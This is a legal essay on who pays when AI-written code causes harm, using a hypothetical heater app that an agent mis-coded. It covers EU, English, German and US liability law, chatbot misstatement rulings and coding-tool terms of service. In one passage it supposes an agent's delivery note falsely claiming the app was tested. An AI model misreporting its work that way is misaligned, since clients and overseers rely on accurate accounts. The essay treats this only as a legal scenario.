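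The guest has three years to start proceedings from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Substantially modifying a product starts a new ten-year period, which could matter for apps that agents keep rebuilding.

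### Open-source software

Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under Recital 14, contributing to such software does not count as making it available on the market. The Node.js contributor who promised to answer for his bugs therefore did not become liable for them as a manufacturer merely by contributing the code.

The exemption depends on whether people supply the software commercially. Someone is normally acting commercially if they charge for an open-source program or demand personal data for purposes other than improving the program's security, compatibility or interoperability. A supply can be commercial even when it is free, so the directive also covers a business that gives away an app to attract customers, but not a hobbyist with no business purpose. Hobbyists fare better under this exemption than they would under the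 German animal rule.

Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds volunteers' code into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that code, although the volunteers are not. If the agent had used a free library to convert temperatures and the mistake had been in that library, the firm would owe the guest the full amount and the volunteer who wrote the library would owe nothing. That seems fair, since the firm was paid for the app and could have tested it. But an agent can add dozens of libraries in an afternoon, and a firm that doesn't read the agent's output may not know whose code its product contains.

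### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used exclusively for professional purposes, and to data used for professional purposes. Recital 24 also excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from a covered kind of damage.

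The table shows what the heater firm would owe under the directive if the client were one person letting a few flats:

| Loss | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| The guest's medical bills and lost earnings | Yes |
| The guest's pain and suffering | If national law compensates it |
| The cost of recovering private photos that the app deleted from the guest's phone | Yes |
| A laptop that the client uses for both work and private life, ruined by an overheating heater | Yes |
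| The bookings that the update deleted | No |
| Rent that the client lost because the bookings had gone | No |

If the client were a company, it could not claim for anything. The rules for the laptop and the bookings look inconsistent, because property qualifies if its owner uses it even partly in private, while data is excluded if its owner uses it even partly for work. According to Recital 22, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. A better reason to treat the client and the guest differently is that the client could have bargained with the firm over price, testing and compensation. This reason is convincing if the client is a hotel chain with its own lawyers, but less so if the client is someone with three flats.

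Much software can do serious harm without injuring anyone. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, a bank that leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive would not give those customers a claim for their lost money. But its Article 2 preserves claims on other grounds, so the client in the heater case can still sue the firm for breach of contract over the 30,000 euros. The separate AI Liability Directive never became law. Jahangir (2026) discusses its withdrawal with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

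### National legislation

All 27 member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its act in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a report by the technology site ifun.de. Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. He has a personal interest, since he was about to release his own app and builds his tools with Claude Code.

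The delay could affect victims, because European Union law generally does not allow one private party to enforce a directive against another before the state has put it into national law. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person who is harmed by the delay may have a claim against the state. But a guest burned in a country without the new legislation might first have to argue that the country's older law already covers software.

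States may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive except where it permits this, and some national drafts may exceed that limit. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases, so people injured by the same app could find it easier to win in Finland than in Germany.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

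Product liability applies after someone has suffered harm. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation, instead sets security requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The Act would normally cover the heater app, because it connects phones to heaters.

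Article 13 of the Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, including open-source components not supplied commercially, so that those components do not compromise the product's security. A manufacturer might check whether a component receives regular security updates, look it up in a database of known vulnerabilities or run extra tests. It must also keep a list of the software components in its product, covering at least those it uses directly. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains that component and deal with the problem in its own product.

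It is unclear whether an agent's code is such a component. The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system, which is broad enough to include almost any piece of a program. It is less clear whether the code comes from a third party. The heater firm set the task and generated the code inside its own project, so the code could be seen as the firm's own work, just as a table leg is the carpenter's work even if the saw belongs to someone else. But unlike a saw, the agent determined part of the design, namely how to convert the temperatures.

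The carpenter's view seems better, because the tool maker did not supply a finished temperature converter for customers to build into their products. On that view, the firm made the code itself and cannot treat it as a supplier's part. A ready-made library that the agent downloaded would still be a third-party component.

The firm is unlikely to gain much from the distinction, since its product has to meet the Act's security requirements either way. It would also be strange to check a library that thousands of people already use but not code that has been run only in the agent's own tests.

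The Act would do little to help the guest claim for the burns, because a mistaken conversion isn't a security weakness. It would matter if the agent had left the heaters accessible from the internet and a stranger had turned them up. If the firm had broken a mandatory security rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the guest could rely on the presumption of a defect. Under Article 13 of the liability directive, the stranger's part in the injury would not reduce what the firm owes the guest.

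### England

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 directive into UK law, imposes strict liability for defective goods. The new directive does not change the Act in England. Mills & Reeve report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the Act covers only tangible products, so pure software and AI supplied as a service will probably fall outside it. The Act can apply when AI is part of a physical product, and Whittaker gives robots as an example.

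In England, the guest's claim could therefore depend on whether the app came installed in the heaters. If a manufacturer had sold them with the faulty software inside, the guest could argue that the heater was a defective product. But here the heater firm supplied the app separately, so the guest would probably have to prove negligence. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce as saying that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means with the guest. This difference in treatment is hard to defend, because the same faulty code causes the same burns in both cases.

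The rule may change. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Law Commission is reviewing whether the regime should extend to intangible products such as downloadable software. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, ideas in the consultation include keeping the existing defences but updating them for digital products, and restarting the long time limit after a producer substantially modifies a product. Northern Ireland's position already differs because it has to implement the new European directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains.

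### The United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Its commentary notes that American sales law treats mass-marketed software as a good and software developed for one customer as a service. That distinction could hurt the guest's case, because the firm made the heater app for one client.

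Courts have also tried to separate a program's workings from the information it conveys. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a formula judges used to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. On this reasoning, the heater app is much easier to classify as a product, because it operates a heater without the guest having to act on its advice.

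The division has been clearest in lawsuits over social media. In October 2023, a state judge in Los Angeles rejected young users' product liability claims against several platforms but allowed a negligence claim to continue. A month later, a federal judge in California hearing similar claims against the same companies declined to classify the platforms as a whole and looked at individual features instead. She let some product claims proceed, including claims over parental controls and age verification.

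A federal judge in Florida applied a similar distinction to AI in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, killed himself. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Because the ruling was preliminary, the judge did not decide whether the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

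A mistaken temperature conversion is a defect in how an app works, so the Florida ruling would support the guest. But a court could decide that the heater firm had provided a service to its client, and then the guest would have to prove negligence. If the firm had sold the same 6,000 lines to thousands of landlords through an app store, the guest would have a much better chance of bringing a strict liability claim. The European directive makes no such distinction, so the firm would be a manufacturer whether it had one customer or thousands.

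## Liability for work done by others

Where product liability law does not cover the heater app, as is probably true in England, the guest has to show that somebody was careless. The employee who delivered 6,000 unread lines of code is the obvious person to accuse, but is unlikely to have 200,000 euros. The guest would do better to claim from the firm, because people who have others do their work must often pay for what goes wrong, even if they did nothing wrong themselves.

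### How an employer becomes liable

To hold an employer vicariously liable, a claimant has to establish three things:

1. An employee committed a wrong, such as negligence, for which the claimant could sue that employee.
2. The employee worked for the defendant under a contract of employment or something very like one.
3. The wrong was closely connected with the work the employee was there to do.

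The UK Supreme Court confirmed the tests for the relationship and the connection in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). The American rule is similar. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope includes work the employer assigned, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee never meant to serve the employer.

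A firm gains nothing by showing that it hired a good programmer, trained them well and gave them plenty of time.

An employer is usually liable even if it had forbidden what the employee did. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and damaged it, although his employer had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses. The company was liable because he was still doing his job, however badly. Similarly, a software firm that bans coding agents would probably be liable if an employee secretly used one to finish a client's app.

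An employer may escape vicarious liability when an employee acts on a grudge. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, had the job of passing payroll data to the company's external auditors. He also put the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online because he was angry about a disciplinary matter. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, since he was pursuing a vendetta against his employer and not doing its business. If a programmer had an agent plant a fault in the heater app to ruin the firm, the firm might not be liable, for the same reason.

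### The right to control the work

Courts used to identify employees by asking who controlled their work. In 1880 Lord Justice Bramwell described a servant as someone whose master could tell them how to do their work. This description fits skilled professionals such as surgeons less well than it fits farmhands. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), the Court of Appeal held a hospital liable after treatment left a patient with a nearly useless hand, even though no manager could have told the doctors how to treat it.

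Lord Phillips updated the test in *Various Claimants v Catholic Child Welfare Society* (2012). Many employees have skills that nobody else at their company could direct, so the test is now whether the employer can tell them what to do, not how to do it. The American Restatement still refers to the manner and means of the work, but its definition requires only that the employer have the right to control them, whether or not it uses that right.

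*Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016) shows how little control over events this requires. Susan Cox managed the kitchen at a prison in Swansea. She had just told the prisoners to stop carrying supplies when one of them tried to get past her with two sacks and dropped one on her back. The prisoner was not an employee, but the Supreme Court thought the relationship was close enough to employment because he was doing assigned work that was part of running the prison. The ministry therefore had to pay damages, even though its authority over him gave it no control over the sack.

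This is another counterexample to the claim that people must pay only for what they control, and it is closer to software than the runaway horses. A developer who uses a coding agent is in much the position Lord Phillips described. They decide what the agent works on and can stop it at any time, but have little say in how it writes each line.

### Independent contractors

A customer is not normally vicariously liable for an independent contractor's actions. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), 126 people alleged that a doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations that the bank required of job applicants. The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the form he filled in. But he had other patients and clients, could refuse an examination, and received a fee for each report. Lady Hale held that he was in business on his own account, so the bank was not vicariously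 liable for any assaults.

One reason for the distinction is that a contractor can charge for the risk and insure against it. The customer can still be liable for its own carelessness, such as hiring an obviously incompetent contractor. In the heater case, the firm is the client's contractor, so the client is not liable to the guest for the firm's negligence merely because it ordered the app.

If a coding agent were a person, it would look more like an employee than a contractor, since it works inside the firm's project, on the firm's instructions, and has no business of its own. But *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith* (1946) complicates the question of whose employee it would be. A harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver to a firm loading a ship, and the driver carelessly injured someone. The hirers told him which cargo to move, but the authority was liable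 because it had kept the right to control how he worked the crane. Like the authority, the maker of a coding tool hires out something skilled and keeps more influence over how it works than the customer has.

### Why nobody is vicariously liable for an AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks English courts would never reach the question of whether the hirer or the supplier is liable. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains that an AI without legal personality cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable if an employee uses an AI negligently, and Whittaker adds that the analysis is the same as for any other careless employee.

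This reasoning is correct as a matter of doctrine, but oddly, it can make the firm's liability depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code. If a human programmer at the heater firm had typed the faulty conversion, a court could well find that careless, and the firm would have to pay. If an agent produces the same line, the guest has to find carelessness somewhere else, such as in the decision not to test the app. The guest can probably do that when the employee checked nothing. But if the employee tested the app thoroughly and still missed the fault, nobody may have committed a wrong, and the firm would owe nothing on this basis.

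It is hard to find a good reason for the difference. In the 2012 case, Lord Phillips listed the usual justifications for making employers pay. An employer is more likely than the employee to have insurance and be able to compensate the victim. The employee was working on the employer's behalf and as part of its business, and the employer created the risk by assigning the work and had some control over the employee. All of these apply to a firm that gives the work to a coding agent.

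### Duties that nobody can hand over

Non-delegable duties avoid the problem, because a person who holds one and gives the task to someone else is still liable for breaching their own duty. Deka Chambers gives as examples an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to its patients, and the duty owed to highway users by those whose operations on the highway endanger them.

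The leading English case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). Annie Woodland, a ten-year-old, suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson that an outside contractor had organised. Her claim was that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent, and neither worked for the council. The Supreme Court held that the council's duty was non-delegable, so it would be liable if they had been careless. Apart from special cases such as unusually hazardous work, Lord Sumption thought such a duty arises only under these conditions:

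- The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent, as a child, a patient or a prisoner is.
- The claimant was already in the defendant's care, so that the defendant had taken on a positive duty to protect them.
- The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or gives it to others.
- The defendant gave a third party an essential part of that duty, together with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
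- The third party was negligent in carrying out that very task.

The Taskforce left these duties out of its draft and added them to the final Statement. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the company that made it, though it could ask a court to make that company contribute. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks the trust would probably be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use.

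The last of Lord Sumption's conditions makes this less certain. If the company that made the tool was negligent, the trust's position resembles the council's. But if that company also took reasonable care, there is no negligent third party, because an AI owes no duties and so cannot be negligent. A court would then have to extend *Woodland* by asking whether the tool's work was as good as a careful doctor's. That extension seems sensible, since the patient depends on the hospital just as much whether a person or a tool reads the scan, but no English court has yet had to make it.

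The guest in the heater case would gain nothing from the rule on non-delegable duties. The guest was never in the software firm's care, and an adult on holiday isn't especially dependent on the client. The result might be different if the heater had burned a hospital patient or a cleaner employed by the client. The cleaner could rely on the employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin call non-delegable duties rare, and most programmers will write code for people to whom nobody owes such a duty.

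### A chatbot's promise

Some courts have taken the simpler course of treating an AI's output as the company's own conduct. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that Moffatt could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

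Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

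The phrase about a separate legal entity, now famous as Air Canada's defence, was Rivers's description of what the airline's argument implied. He found negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show a lack of reasonable care, although people often describe the case as if the airline were automatically liable for its chatbot. Rivers reached that finding quickly. Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and he never discussed how the airline might have tested it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. That is a reasonable prediction, although a small claims decision in which neither side had a lawyer is weak support for it.

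The UK Taskforce reached a similar view without relying on strict liability. Whittaker reports that a company will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it held out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin therefore advise companies to tell users they are dealing with an AI whose answers may be wrong.

### German rulings on chatbots and search summaries

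On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a case about Aesthetify, a German company that sells beauty treatments. Its chatbot had falsely told website visitors that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in aesthetic medicine. Aesthetify argued that the AI ran largely on its own. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court asked whether the company was responsible for the tool and had sufficient influence over it. Aesthetify had that influence because it could give the chatbot instructions and filter its answers by keyword. The court treated the false answers as the company's own conduct, rejected the idea that an AI is a third party, and ordered the company to stop making the claims. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

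Two weeks later, on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court decided a case against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. When someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, the summary began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with other businesses. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), none of the linked pages connected the publisher to those businesses, and the source cited first did not mention the publisher.

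The court held Google directly liable, and direct liability under this rule of German law does not require fault. It reasoned that the AI summary was a new statement with its own wording and structure, not a list of other people's pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. German courts had been lenient with search engines because people need them to use the internet, but people do not need AI summaries. Google could also have checked the summary against its sources, but did not do so even after the publisher complained.

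Google replied that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that being able to discover a falsehood doesn't excuse whoever stated it, and that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check every source behind it. They also worried that the publisher would have no remedy if Google were not liable, because the publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages for an accusation none of them had made. The court avoided this gap in responsibility by attributing the statement to Google, which had chosen to offer the summaries.

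Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). It told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). Google can also cite a Berlin ruling of 1 June that reached a different conclusion in a dispute about trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges thought users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial communication.

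Vetrugno argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that the Munich and Hamm rulings converge with two earlier ones from Frankfurt and Hamburg. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. That conclusion is premature given the Berlin decision, which he does not mention.

### From statements to code

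These cases concern false statements, which cause harm in a different way from faulty code. Air Canada could at least argue about whose promise it was. The heater firm has little room for that kind of argument, because it sold the app as its own product. The guest's difficulty is proving that somebody was careless, and the rulings help less with that.

The German cases ended in orders to stop rather than compensation, so the Munich court didn't need to find fault. A guest who sued the firm for damages under Germany's general law of negligence would have to show fault, although the new product liability rules offer a way to claim without showing it. Moffatt received compensation, but only after a finding of carelessness.

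The Munich court's point about influence also doesn't fit a software firm well. Google runs the AI behind its summaries, whereas the heater firm rents its agent and cannot change the model. The Hamm court's test fits better. It was enough that Aesthetify could instruct and filter the chatbot, even without controlling each answer, and the heater firm could do at least as much with its agent. The firm could also read the code before anyone used it, while a chatbot's answer reaches the customer at once.

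The refusal to accept certain excuses does carry over to code. If Google's users did not have to check its summaries against a few links, it would be strange to expect the client to check 6,000 lines of code, or the guest to check anything. The argument that the AI acted independently, as if it were a third party, should fail for code too. A California statute already bars that argument for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI. DLA Piper notes that such a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the statute does not make anybody strictly liable.

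Coding agents also write statements about their work. Suppose an agent writes in a delivery note that it has tested the app with American phones, the employee forwards the note unread, and the client relies on it. These facts are very close to those in *Moffatt*, and the client could have a claim for misrepresentation as well as for breach of contract.

Defamation law is a poor guide to code, because reviewing an AI's output can make a company's legal position worse. Mishcon de Reya reports the Taskforce's view that a company is more likely to count as the publisher of an AI's defamatory statement if someone there reviewed it first. But Whittaker says that several common defences will be unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. A programmer who knew only the first point might decide that it is safer not to review AI-written code. That would be a mistake for the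 heater app, because the guest would complain that the programmer had not reviewed the code.

### Should the AI count as an agent?

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for the mistakes of people it hires to write summaries, and it must honour contracts that a human agent signs in its name. If using AI instead let companies escape liability, they would have a reason besides lower cost to replace their writers, lawyers and doctors. Schneier and Sanders accept that the Munich ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries, but think the result would be good if it forced Google to make errors very rare.

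The incentive they describe is real, and the Taskforce's reasoning leaves the same anomaly in English law. The American Law Institute took a different view of software in 2006. In a comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement, it said that a computer program cannot be an agent and is an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

The choice between "agent" and "instrument" affects liability. A builder whose well-maintained drill snaps and injures a passer-by is normally liable only if the builder was careless, whereas a builder whose employee carelessly injures a passer-by is liable even if the builder was careful. Schneier and Sanders's proposal would therefore protect the guest more than the Restatement does, but only if an AI can be said to have done its work carelessly.

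In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) observe that liability in many areas of law, including copyright and criminal law, can depend on what someone intended. Current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, so such rules might leave the use of AI immune from liability. Ayres and Balkin propose applying objective standards, which courts already know well. These standards compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of anyone's state of mind. Ayres and Balkin stress that the AI programs themselves are not the responsible actors.

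In the heater app case, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful programmer would have treated a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. The answer is surely no, so the firm would have to pay even if its employee had tested the app thoroughly, just as it would if a person had written the line. Employers have paid for their employees' mistakes for centuries without being at fault themselves, which answers the objection that the firm did nothing wrong.

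Choosing whom to compare the agent with is harder. Agents make some mistakes that no competent person would make, and they catch others that most people would miss. If courts compared them only with human programmers, firms might escape liability for faults that any good agent would have avoided.

The proposal also needs to identify the right principal. When a careless employee harms someone, the victim can hold the employer vicariously liable, but not the team leader who supervised the employee. If courts treated coding agents as agents in the legal sense, the firm should likewise answer for the agent's mistakes, and the employee who typed the instructions should answer only for their own. Otherwise a junior programmer would be liable as an employer is, but without an employer's income.

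Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would go further than Ayres and Balkin and let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional. They set out factors for deciding when to do so for a particular legal purpose, and keep this separate from whether an AI is a legal person. Intent matters more for fraud or copyright than for the heater app, because negligence doesn't require it. But their conclusion is useful here too: attributing an AI's conduct to people and firms achieves the practical aims of those who support legal personality for AI, without giving it legal status.

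### What the firm owes

In the heater case as it stands, the guest can rely on existing law. If the employee was careless in delivering the app without reading or properly testing it, the firm is vicariously liable for the burns, because its employee committed a wrong while doing the job.

A manager's order to deliver by five o'clock makes little difference to the guest's claim. A court might decide that the employee did what could reasonably be expected in five hours, but then the carelessness was probably the manager's, and the firm is vicariously liable for the manager too. The firm can also be negligent itself, for example by having no system for testing safety-critical code. The guest doesn't have to choose between these arguments in advance.

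Responsibility for the client's 30,000 euro loss is simpler to determine. The firm promised to supply the app and its updates, so it is responsible under the contract for how it carried out that promise, whether it used an employee, a subcontractor or an agent. How much it owes depends mainly on what the contract says about quality and limits on liability.

### What is left for the employee

Vicarious liability makes the firm liable as well as the employee. In England and the United States, a claimant can sue either or both but cannot recover the same loss twice. In practice, claimants sue the firm because it has the money and the insurance.

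The employee is most at risk when the firm cannot pay. John Babb, an employed surveyor, signed a report on a house for a mortgage lender, and the buyers relied on it. His employer later went bankrupt and had no insurance to cover the claim. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held by a majority that Babb was personally liable to the surviving buyer for the loss. Most programmers are safer when a client has lost only money, because the client has normally relied on the firm rather than on a named individual. A programmer who sent the client a signed personal assurance that the app was safe would be closer to Babb's position. For bodily injury, as in the guest's case, a programmer can be liable without having given such an assurance.

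The employer may also try to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, a co-worker. The father won damages from the company, and the company's insurers then sued the son in its name. The House of Lords held by three to two that the son had broken an implied promise in his contract to take reasonable care, and had to reimburse the company.

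The decision in *Lister* was unpopular, and British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims against employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. In *Morris v Ford Motor Company* (1973), the Court of Appeal refused to let another company use Ford's name to sue a careless Ford employee. But employers still have the right to recover their losses from a careless employee, and one without insurance might be tempted to use it.

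An employee whose firm set an impossible deadline has a good defence if the firm seeks reimbursement for damages it had to pay. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), a patient died after an inexperienced doctor gave an anaesthetic, and the hospital board wanted the doctor to reimburse it in full. The Court of Appeal refused because the board was itself at fault for not supervising the doctor properly, and made the board bear most of the damages. A firm that allowed five hours for a job that needed twenty would have the same difficulty recovering its money from the employee.

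Other countries protect employees more directly:

- German labour courts make an employee pay the employer nothing for slight negligence and a share for ordinary negligence. For gross negligence the employee usually has to pay in full, though the courts can reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to the salary.
- France's highest civil court held in the *Costedoat* case (2000) that employees who stay within the limits of their assigned task are not personally liable to outsiders. The employee there was a helicopter pilot whose weedkiller had drifted onto a neighbour's land. There are exceptions, notably for intentional crimes.
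- California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their job.

For most employees, dismissal is a greater risk than a lawsuit. A single mistake can justify dismissal if the stakes are high. In *Taylor v Alidair* (1978), the Court of Appeal found that an airline had fairly dismissed a pilot after one bad landing. A firm would find it harder to justify dismissing the heater employee for not reading the code if its own manager had made reading it impossible. This is another reason for the employee to have put the warning in writing. In most of the United States, employers can dismiss people without giving a good reason.

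### The freelancer's position

A freelancer who sells the same app directly to the client has no employer to answer for their work. They owe the client whatever the contract promises and can also be liable to the guest in negligence.

Freelancers can use the contract to protect themselves against the client's claim. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English court will generally uphold a reasonable clause in standard business terms that limits liability for lost bookings. But no contract term or notice can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and a term in the client's contract would not normally bind the guest.

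Trading through a limited company gives a freelancer only partial protection. The company is the party to the contract, so the client will normally have to claim from it. But a person who carelessly causes a bodily injury is liable for it even when working for their own company, so the guest could still sue the freelancer personally.

If the heater firm hires the freelancer to write the app, and the freelancer is a true independent contractor, the firm isn't vicariously liable to the guest for the freelancer's negligence. It still answers to the client under its own contract. But courts look at the working relationship rather than the label, so if a freelancer works full-time for one firm, under its managers and on its systems, the relationship may be close enough to employment to make the firm vicariously liable. That would help the guest but not necessarily protect the freelancer. The firm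 could still sue for breach of the freelance contract, which may require the freelancer to reimburse it for any claim, and the insurers' agreement after *Lister* was about employees.

Insurance is therefore much more important to a freelancer than to an employee. A freelancer whose policy excluded AI-written code could lose their home paying damages for the guest's burns, while an employee who made the same mistake at a solvent firm would probably lose their job at worst.

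## The view that the maker of the AI tool should share the liability

That freelancer might reasonably ask why the company that supplied the coding agent pays nothing. The freelancer missed the mix-up between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but the company's product introduced it.

### Reasons to make the tool maker pay

A tool maker has much more influence over an agent than its customers do. It trained the model or chose somebody else's, wrote the agent's standing instructions, and decided which actions need a person's permission. The heater firm can catch a unit error in its own app, but the tool maker may be able to make such errors rarer in all its customers' apps.

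The tool maker also knows more about the errors than a freelancer who uses the tool. A freelancer may give an agent a few hundred tasks a year, whereas the maker can test each new version on many thousands and hear complaints from all its customers. Justice Traynor wanted manufacturers to pay partly because they can anticipate dangers that the public cannot, and a tool maker is better placed to do that than a freelancer.

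Traynor's point about spreading the cost applies too. If a tool has a million subscribers, the guest's 200,000 euros come to 20 cents per subscriber, while the same bill could ruin a freelancer.

Competition already gives tool makers some reason to reduce errors, because customers may leave if the agent's code keeps crashing. But customers are less likely to notice an error that burns a stranger a year later. If tool makers had to pay for some of those burns, they would have more reason to look for such errors.

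### Reasons not to

The tool maker usually doesn't know what the code is for. The same tool may write a restaurant menu and software for a radiotherapy machine. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), a legal paper, adds that AI systems are prone to "function creep", which makes it harder for a manufacturer to foresee the harm they may do. The heater firm, by contrast, knew that its app would control heaters in flats rented by foreign tourists.

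Making the tool maker pay for everything might also make developers careless. Only the firm was able to test the heater app, and it would have less reason to do so if the tool maker always paid.

Broad liability could also reduce the supply of useful tools. A tool maker might raise prices for everyone, so a student writing a game would help pay for burns caused by heater software. Or it might ban customers from using the tool for heating, transport and medicine, where a good agent may prevent more mistakes than it makes. Companies that give their models away have no subscribers to share the cost, so they might stop publishing them. Nobody knows how much of this would happen, and tool makers have an interest in predicting the worst.

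These objections apply mostly to making the tool maker pay for everything, and are much weaker against making it pay a share for its own failings. Suppose its tests had shown that a new version often confused units, and it released that version without telling anyone. The tool maker would have known about a danger that its customers didn't know about, and it would be hard to defend making them pay for all the damage.

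### Terms of service

For now, contracts mostly settle how liability is divided between tool makers and their customers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Google, Cursor and Replit, as they stood on 12 February 2026. The search began with a published list of 90 AI coding assistants and kept widely used ones with public terms. Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted the clauses by subject, such as ownership and liability, then discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

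The providers all give users whatever rights they have in the output, and make users responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful. GitHub's terms place full responsibility for Copilot's suggestions on the user. Replit accepts no liability for the accuracy of content on its service. Some providers, including Replit and Cursor, also require users to indemnify them, which means covering the provider's losses if somebody else makes a claim. Treude observes that under these terms, whatever an agent does counts as the user's own use of the tool, however much the agent did by itself. That was sensible for tools that completed code as a programmer typed, but Treude doubts that it suits agents that plan and carry out changes over many steps.

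For example, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 2025, make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include an agent's changes to software on the user's behalf. Anthropic limits its total liability to what the user paid over the previous six months or 100 dollars, whichever is greater. A freelancer who pays 20 dollars a month could therefore recover at most 120 dollars towards the guest's 200,000 euros. The user also agrees to indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from any product they build with the service, so if the guest sued Anthropic, it could try to seek reimbursement from the freelancer. The terms acknowledge that some jurisdictions do not allow all of these limits.

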